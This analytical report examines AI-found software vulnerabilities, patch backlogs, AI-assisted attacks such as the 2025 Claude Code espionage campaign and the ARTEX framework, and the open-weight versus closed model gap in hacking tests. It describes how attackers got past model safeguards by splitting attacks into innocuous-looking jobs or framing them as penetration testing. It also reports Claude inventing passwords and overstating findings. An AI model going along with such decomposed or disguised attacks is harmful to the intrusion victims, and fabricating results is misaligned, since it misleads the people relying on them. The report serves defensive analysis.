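VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes. Both numbers come from Anthropic, whose public ledger of individual findings lists 217 as "fixed". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines the higher figure to include every flaw patched after it was reported. Cornelißen adds that these flaws count even if the maintainer never replied.

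The higher figure is the better estimate of how many patches exist. Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the maintainers' record look worse than it is, because nobody has yet told them about most of those findings. A fairer comparison is with the 5,087 disclosed flaws, of which about 12% have a known patch. That is still a low share. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Garrity's article ends by promoting its products.)

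Garrity's case about delay is stronger. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only two duplicates in the ledger in September, but by November there were more than 1,600. Garrity attributes the increase to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else finds and fixes the flaw first. Users still get the fix, but attackers could also have found the flaw during the wait.

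The rise in duplicates also led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are valid. Anthropic counts duplicates as valid, so the rise doesn't contradict that figure. However, between 26 August, for which EconoTimes gives numbers, and November, reviewed findings rose by 1,368 while valid findings rose by 1,433, so Anthropic must have reclassified some earlier findings or changed how it counts them.

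### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and the Linux kernel runs Android phones, most web servers and many home routers. On 4 November OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the results of an automated search of the Linux kernel. Groups of AI agents looked for flaws, checked whether they were real, worked out whether an attacker could exploit them, and wrote patches.

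Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that a system using GPT-6 Cyber identified 1,724 Linux flaws and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator-level control. It used at least ten previously unknown techniques. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw.

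An attacker can use these 948 flaws only after getting a program to run on the machine. They are most dangerous when combined with a flaw like PHP's, because the attacker could then go from the web server's limited permissions to control of the whole machine.

OpenAI's agents wrote patches for all 948 flaws, but a kernel maintainer has to accept each patch before it becomes part of Linux. OpenAI says maintainers are moving quickly. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That total covers flaws from every source, so it doesn't show how many of OpenAI's 948 the project has fixed.

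Accepted patches still have to reach users' machines. Distributors such as Red Hat and Ubuntu test the new kernel and package it for their users, who usually have to restart their machines to run it. A router needs an update from its manufacturer, which may have stopped supporting that model. Meanwhile, the patches are public. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing about a third of the flaws in public.

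### Where reports and patches get stuck

Someone first has to separate the real flaws from the false reports. The 94.2% figure applies only to the sixth of Anthropic's findings that outside firms have reviewed, and results for individual projects can be much worse. According to VulnCheck, by early November the maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. They had yet to judge the other nine.

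Part of the gap may come from different standards. A reviewer can call a bug valid after reproducing it, even if the maintainer knows that no attacker could reach the faulty code. The models also tend to overstate how serious bugs are. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% when maintainers did the rating. Finding out that a report is overstated can take a lot of work. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours checking five "confirmed" findings and ending up with a single low-severity flaw.

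Much of this work falls on volunteers. The Linux Foundation says open-source maintainers are under more stress than ever, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic is also short of reviewers. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched a service that sends reports straight from its models to projects that sign up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

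Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts. This spares its developers the work of handling these reports in secret, but attackers can read the posts before a fix exists. The policy is reasonable if the severity ratings are right.

Patches then need testing, because a change that fixes one flaw can break something else. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This average probably leaves out the hardest cases, since it can't include flaws that haven't been patched. Organisations that receive a patch have to test it again on their own systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's.

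Disclosure deadlines put pressure on slow software makers. Under the usual convention, the finder publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. If attackers are finding the same flaws, a long period of secrecy protects users less than it used to. A company with paid security staff can probably meet the new deadline, but a volunteer with dozens of reports may not. Publication would then give attackers the details of an unpatched flaw.

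Some devices never get patched. Horne criticised organisations for running systems that their makers no longer support, and the NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch exists. Many trailing-edge organisations run unsupported or unpatched systems, and finding flaws faster does little for them unless someone also updates or replaces their machines.

### What a patch shows an attacker

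To turn a patch into an attack, someone has to pick out the changes that affect security, work out what they prevent, and build an input that the unpatched version would mishandle.

A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. If the fix for the FFmpeg flaw that automated tests kept missing added a line rejecting video frames with 65,536 slices, anyone who read that line would know which number to try. Attackers can read changes to open-source software directly, often with a note explaining them, but for closed software they have to compare the compiled programs. An AI agent can do each step and test its own results.

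Attacks now sometimes begin within days of a flaw becoming public, as in the four-hour break-in of August 2026 and the October attacks on PHP. Capable attackers can move this quickly, but most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two. One was in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, and the other in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing server.

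Garrity concludes that the danger from these flaws was overstated. That may be right for most of them, although some of the 442 are recent and investigators don't notice every attack. Ghost and Rejetto HFS are programs that people commonly connect to the internet, where attackers can reach them directly. An organisation that can't install every patch at once should therefore start with the machines that outsiders can reach.

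Attackers may become less selective as exploits get cheaper. OpenAI's figure of $1,280 per flaw covered finding the flaw as well as exploiting it, so an attacker who starts from a published patch should spend less. Trying to build an exploit from each of a month's thousand kernel patches would therefore cost at most about $1.3 million, which a government could easily afford.

### How a backlog grows

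To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group of software makers has 10,000 unfixed findings and can fix 200 a week. The result depends mostly on how many new ones arrive:

| New findings per week | Backlog after a year | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 weeks |
| 150 | 7,400 | 200 weeks |
| 200 | 10,000 | Never |
| 250 | 12,600 | Never, and it keeps growing |

If more than 200 findings arrive each week, the queue grows without limit. A better model makes this more likely unless it also speeds up fixes. Anthropic's open-source reports followed this pattern between May and November, when about 150 flaws were disclosed each week and about 23 were patched.

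The group could fix the dangerous flaws first, but only if it knows which they are. If the model rates 91.5% of the 10,000 as high or critical, as Claude did, fixing those takes about 46 weeks, and putting them first saves almost no time. If the share is 51.3%, as the maintainers' ratings suggest, fixing them takes about 26 weeks. Accurate severity ratings could therefore speed up fixes for the most dangerous flaws as much as a large increase in staff would.

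### Record patching and the November outages

In autumn 2026, software makers were releasing patches in record numbers. Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue by 9 November, or about 300 a day.

Installing more patches raises the chance of an outage, even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 20 a month has about a 2% chance of an outage that month, and one that installs 300 has about a 26% chance. Hurried testing would raise the risk further.

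Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

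Officials did not tie the other outages to patching. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, but that does not rule out a bad patch. The NSA case is good evidence that hurried patching can disrupt even a highly skilled technical organisation, but the week as a whole is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

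### Patches written by AI

If AI can find flaws faster than people fix them, one remedy is to have it write the patches too. Many Glasswing members already do this, and OpenAI's kernel run shows that it can work in bulk. But a patch may block one route to the flaw and leave another open, as PHP's October fix did, or it may remove the flaw but stop the program from working properly.

Reliable failure rates for current models are hard to find, since DARPA's contest and the Battlegrounds matches both date from 2025. The Hacker News warns that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. It reports that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks did so, but that figure covers writing code in general, so it isn't a failure rate for patches.

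People also have to review the patches. If each review took two hours, one maintainer would need about 47 working weeks to get through OpenAI's 948 patches. Automatic tests could shorten this by rejecting patches that leave the exploit working or break existing functions. Where tests are thorough, a maintainer might reasonably approve simple fixes quickly and spend more time on complicated ones.

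### Better reports and more people to handle them

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme pays for some of the human work. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, reassess its severity, remove duplicates and often write the patch. Without this screening, the models' many false positives would add to the maintainers' backlog (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*). In its first five days the programme worked with 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

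Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that also checks every finding and includes reproducible evidence. Fifteen projects have received reports of 120 flaws from this search and fixed 80% of them. That averages eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project can't alone explain Anthropic's much lower fix rate. Cornelißen may have chosen more responsive projects, but the result suggests that well-prepared reports are much more likely to lead to a fix.

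Money for maintainers helps most when it pays for people's time. Anthropic's $35 million in credits can pay for drafting patches and sorting reports, but can't pay a volunteer to take a day off work and review the results. Its $4 million in donations would come to less than $6,000 per project if spread evenly over the 680 projects that have received its reports.

Companies patch their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is more than 700 a week, about thirty times the rate at which open-source projects patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer or going through a disclosure process.

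### Automatic updates and checks before release

Automatic updates shorten the last step, from patch to installation. They suit browsers and phones, where the maker controls the software and a failed update rarely stops a business from operating. They are riskier on servers, because one bad update can reach every customer at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

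Software makers can reduce this danger by updating a small share of machines first and waiting for complaints. But attackers can study the patch as soon as the first machines receive it. If an update goes to 1% of machines on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the fourth, most users spend three days exposed to an exploit that an agent might write in hours. A maker might accept the risk of a faster rollout for flaws that outsiders can reach over the internet, and keep the slower rollout for other flaws.

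Checks before release avoid most of these problems. They don't help software already in use, but they can reduce the number of new flaws waiting to be fixed. Cost and competition have often led companies to release first and repair later. Martin reports that the British government plans to consult on whether to hold technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to search their code for flaws before they sell it. Such a law would need to treat volunteers differently, because a maintainer who gives code away can't recover the cost of a lawsuit from customers.

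## What AI has changed in real attacks so far

Until autumn 2026 there was little public evidence that AI had led to more break-ins, although attackers had been using AI agents for at least a year. Then in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary precautions could have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

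### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

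The group's software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, writing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

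Anthropic estimated from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The share depends on what is being measured. In the example, the person supplied only about 3 or 4% of the working time, but made the decision to attack.

Claude invented some results, including passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security testing tools, so Claude supplied labour more than new techniques.

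The case is good evidence that an agent could carry out most steps of a real intrusion in 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI got the group into more networks, because nobody knows how many of the 30 a human team would have broken into. Also, Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude.

Most of the misuse Anthropic caught was less ambitious. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts were used to write malware, but only 6.5% (54 accounts) were used to help attackers move through a network they had already entered. The figures exclude attackers who escaped notice or used other companies' models.

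### British incident counts stayed level at first

The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. That increase came before the espionage campaign, which Anthropic believes was the first documented attack that AI carried out largely by itself. The count can therefore more than double without such autonomous agents.

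The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate then held roughly steady between October 2025 and the agency's 2026 conference. By then, foreign governments were behind most of the incidents. An attack on one small company is rarely nationally significant, so these figures mostly leave out attacks on small businesses, where Murphy and Stone expected AI to do the most damage.

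Martin reported that attacks had still not risen in step with the record number of patches when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026. Horne, the agency's head, nevertheless warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. According to the review, it was highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

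The review also said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. It added that they would need investment and discipline to realise this advantage. This does not contradict Chismon, who was writing about what defenders can safely automate now.

### The rise since September 2026

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the increase. Some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

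The two November statements may be compatible. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is a chapter of the annual review, which covers the year to 31 August, just before the rise began. One statement may also be about the total number of attacks and the other about the number that use AI. If attackers carry out 100 attacks a month and the number using AI grows from 5 to 40, AI-assisted attacks increase eightfold while the total stays the same.

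The rise does fit an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, and so increase attacks on unpatched systems.

### Cheap models and familiar weaknesses

The attackers mostly used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The operator describes a goal in words, and agents carry out the attack. Developers originally built the frameworks for authorised security testing.

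The most prominent framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the engineer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and later took it down. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was available. Withdrawing a published framework is therefore about as ineffective as withdrawing published model weights.

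ARTEX works with almost any model. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The FBI said these were cheap and reasonably capable, and had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Other attackers bought access to models from illegal resellers. Amazon found groups that stole access keys for AI services and used them to run agents that searched for more keys.

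These attackers evidently didn't need the strongest closed models, so keeping Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber from the public would not have stopped them. That doesn't mean wider access to them would be safe. An attacker who can already exploit a forgotten password might do much more damage with a model that can also find new flaws.

Governments and criminals have used ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including the Chinese state group Salt Typhoon, and says they used it to "accelerate their existing workflows". In October a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used it in an attack through ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes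 a criminal group that began using it against financial companies, also in October.

Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the FBI's alert, reports that attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also reports that the ConnectWise attack led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer organisations, though these attempts did not necessarily succeed.

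The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the attacks it had seen were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes a typical example. Agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for secret keys that developers had left there by mistake, then used the keys to enter the developers' organisations. A person could have run the same search, but an agent can check far more code for the same money. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

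### Easy to detect, but hard to stop in time

The NCSC also found these attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. An agent that tries every way into a system triggers many alerts. The FBI agreed that the agents triggered many alerts but said they worked so fast that defenders had trouble keeping up. In some cases attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours.

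An attack's speed matters most to an organisation with no security staff on duty at night. Suppose a company's only security employee works from nine to five, Monday to Friday. A three-hour attack that starts at a random time has about a 67% chance of falling entirely outside those hours. In that case, the employee will read even accurate alarms only after the attacker has taken control. A larger company with staff on duty all night could disconnect the affected machine during the attack.

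This supports Murphy and Stone's concern about trailing-edge organisations more than a general claim that AI favours attackers.

### The attack on the European Commission

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected what its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". It was the first time the EU had reported an attack involving an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The Commission did not name the tool or the attackers. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) cites a Politico report in which an EU official said that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified ARTEX.

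The attack on the European Commission reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) adds that the Commission notified affected individuals but found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly, and knew of no ransom demand.

Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's own response. Regnier said it had temporarily taken down several applications as "a protective and preventive measure" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). That may well have been the right decision, but it shows how an attack can be disruptive even if the intruder steals little.

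The Commission had already disclosed two other cyber incidents that year, so the October attack is poor evidence that AI made the Commission a more frequent target.

### Attacks that AI helped to prevent

The best-known defensive success came in July 2025. Google's *A summer of security* describes how Big Sleep, the company's flaw-finding agent, discovered a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite that only attackers knew about. Google said it had predicted that they were about to use the flaw and stopped them before they could. It believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw in the real world.

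Big Sleep had help from Google's intelligence analysts, who supplied the information that prompted the search. MITRE's entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits a Google analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google refused to give details of how it had foiled the attackers. The flaw and the patch were real, but outsiders can't tell how close the attack was or how much longer the analyst would have needed without the agent.

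British officials have reported a newer defensive effort, Project DROMOS, which uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in government networks. Martin reports that it began as a four-week pilot and then expanded into live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. Some of these issues may not be real, since maintainers have rejected many reports of flaws found by models. Finding a weakness also doesn't show that anyone was about to exploit it.

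There is less evidence about response times. Hugging Face estimated that AI saved it days in analysing its July 2026 break-in, but it had no similar attack analysed without AI for comparison. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse data from the 2025 espionage campaign, but didn't say how much time this saved. Analysis that takes hours can help an organisation work out what an intruder took, but it may come too late to stop an attack that succeeds in under three hours.

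### Why incident counts can mislead

Figures on attacks include only those that someone noticed. This also weakens the NCSC's finding that agent attacks are easy to detect, because the finding rests on attacks that someone did detect. A careful intelligence service might be using stealthier agents without appearing in the figures. Investigators may also miss AI's involvement when an attacker uses a private framework, whereas a widely studied tool like ARTEX is easier to recognise.

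Better detection can increase the number of reported break-ins even when fewer occur. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 organisations one year, and victims notice and report 30% of the break-ins, or 300. If break-ins fall by 10% the next year, to 900, but victims notice and report half of them, reports rise by 50%, to 450.

People can also wrongly blame AI for incidents. The FBI issued its ARTEX alert on 13 November, during a week of major technology outages. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence connecting the alert to the outages.

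Victims and security companies also choose what to disclose and when. The Commission confirmed the attack on its systems four weeks after detecting it, and only after Politico had reported it. Regnier said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information leaves other organisations without a warning. Google and Microsoft sell security products, and Anthropic sells models to defenders, so each benefits when customers believe that AI attacks are serious and that its tools can help. Their reports are still useful because these companies can observe attacks that academics can't, but their case counts depend on who their customers are and which cases they publish.

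The NCSC has nothing to sell, but even it can't show all its evidence. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains that the NCSC's assessments combine public sources with classified intelligence.

Prevented attacks are the hardest to count because, when a company repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, nobody can usually tell whether an attacker would have found it. The SQLite case is unusual because Google had intelligence about what attackers were planning. Counts of attacks tend to understate what defenders have gained from AI because they leave out prevented attacks, but counting every repaired flaw can overstate the gain, since attackers might never have found some of them.

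### Measurements that would help

Several measurements together would give a better picture than a count of AI-assisted attacks:

| Measurement | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days that attackers exploit each year, beside those that defenders find first | Which side is finding new flaws sooner | Investigators discover only some of the exploited ones |
| Time from break-in to detection | Whether defenders notice intruders sooner | Noisier attacks shorten it even if defenders haven't improved |
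| Time from detection to removal of the intruder | Whether AI helps defenders respond | Simple break-ins take less time to clean up |
| Losses by size of organisation | Whether small organisations are falling behind | Small organisations may not report their losses |
| Attacks on a fixed set of decoy machines | Whether attackers are trying more often | A decoy shows attempts, not successful break-ins elsewhere |

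Figures for losses by size of organisation would be the most useful for deciding whom to help. If AI reduces losses at large banks and increases them at small clinics, the total could stay the same while the clinics need urgent support. The figures should include downtime and recovery costs as well as stolen money, since the European Commission lost services for days with no known ransom demand.

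Researchers could estimate how many break-ins a patch prevents if software makers chose at random which machines get an update first. They would compare break-ins on the updated machines with break-ins on those still waiting. Suppose that over three days attackers broke into 10 of every 100,000 updated machines and 60 of every 100,000 others. The early update would then have prevented about 50 break-ins per 100,000 machines. Comparing companies that patch quickly with those that patch slowly would be less reliable, because the quick ones probably have better security in other ways.

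## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

The agents behind the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly ran on cheap open-weight models, which are weaker than the best closed ones. This gap limits the head start that a restricted-access programme can give defenders, because attackers catch up once they can download an equally good model. It also determines how good a model attackers can run unmonitored and defenders can run on their own hardware.

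Britain's AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December it found that the gap had stayed roughly the same, although the best open models had become much more capable.

### How AISI measures the gap

AISI gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tests, finds the closed model that did about equally well, and counts the months between their release dates. Its July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, uses two kinds of test.

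The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, while the eight hardest usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from four months earlier.

The second kind is a cyber range. On one called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

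The two ends of the 4-to-7-month estimate come from different kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and seven on long attacks. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on short tasks, but on the range it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been the best of its time. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. But a real intrusion resembles a range more than a short task, so seven months is probably the better guide to attacks on whole networks.

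AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it didn't tune the models for the tasks, as a determined attacker might. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap has narrowed.

Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data that put open models 4 to 8 months behind.

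### Kimi K3 in July

Open-weight models still trailed the closed frontier in June 2026, as the next major open model showed. Some commentators already thought the gap no longer mattered, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that freely available models had caught up.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives a model a known flaw and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code. Shen (2026) gives the average ExploitBench score for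 the American models in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

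The gap looks very different from one test to another. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, only three months after Mythos Preview first did so in April. But it was much less reliable than Mythos Preview, and it couldn't produce any full exploits for the browser flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was much more dependable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of challenges.

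### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's offensive abilities. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot measured how well the model wrote working exploits and weakened that skill before publishing the weights.

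The model was still good at attacking networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. The following results come from Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, and Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

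| Range | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus software; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 completed; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and fewer permissions; the model starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | 1 of 10 completed | 0 of 10 completed; step 21 of 23 at best |
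| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted route | 0 of 12 completed | 0 of 12 completed |

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it or trick it into helping.

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service four and a half months later and published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. The November date matters more for an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring.

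In early June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot reached that level slightly before the six-month mark, at least in attacks on simulated networks. The prediction was about many companies, so it is too early to judge it fully, but the six-month estimate was not alarmist.

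By December, Mythos 5 was no longer the best closed model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, had solved Zero Energy in every run they finished. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, an open model should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. Martin reports that the NCSC also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

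### What the comparison can't settle

Ten attempts per range are too few to tell the two models apart. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and two in ten with a rate from about 6% to 51%. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models were close, since it also includes the failed attempts. Twelve failures on Zero Energy don't rule out a success rate of up to about 26%.

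The ranges had no defenders, and nothing happened when a model set off an alarm. Faisal notes that AISI did not test exploit writing separately. Kimi K3 had been furthest behind in that skill, and Moonshot had weakened it in the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may therefore still trail Mythos 5 badly at writing exploits.

AISI also switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5. For an attacker without special access, a downloaded model that refuses nothing may already be more useful than a stronger closed model that blocks the request. The gap between open and closed models matters more to intelligence services that might steal access and to vetted defenders who have legal access.

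Release dates also don't show when attackers start using a model well. Investigators who examined attackers' ARTEX installations found that the attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models over the most capable open ones. Price helps to explain why. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

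Attackers may therefore take months to adopt the best open model, which gives defenders a little more time. But a criminal who already has ARTEX running could switch to a better model quickly. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Only three in ten attempts on Doing Life worked, so if failed runs cost the same, each success there cost about $140, still far less than a human expert would charge.

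### How many fixes fit into the head start

A head start protects users only from flaws that defenders find, fix and install patches for before an equally capable open model appears. Suppose that checking a report takes two weeks and writing the patch another two. Four months is about 17 weeks and seven months about 30, so the latest useful time to find a flaw depends on how quickly users install the patch:

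| Who has to install the patch | Time from finding the flaw to installing the patch | Latest useful discovery with a 4-month head start | Latest useful discovery with a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser users with automatic updates | About 4 weeks | Week 13 | Week 26 |
| A company that takes three months to install patches | About 17 weeks | The first day | Week 13 |
| A hospital that takes 471 days | About 71 weeks | None | None |

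Three more months of restricted access would make no difference to the hospital, which would gain more from cutting its installation time by a year. The software makers in the earlier example, who needed 50 weeks to clear their backlog, would get through about a third of it in four months and 60% in seven.

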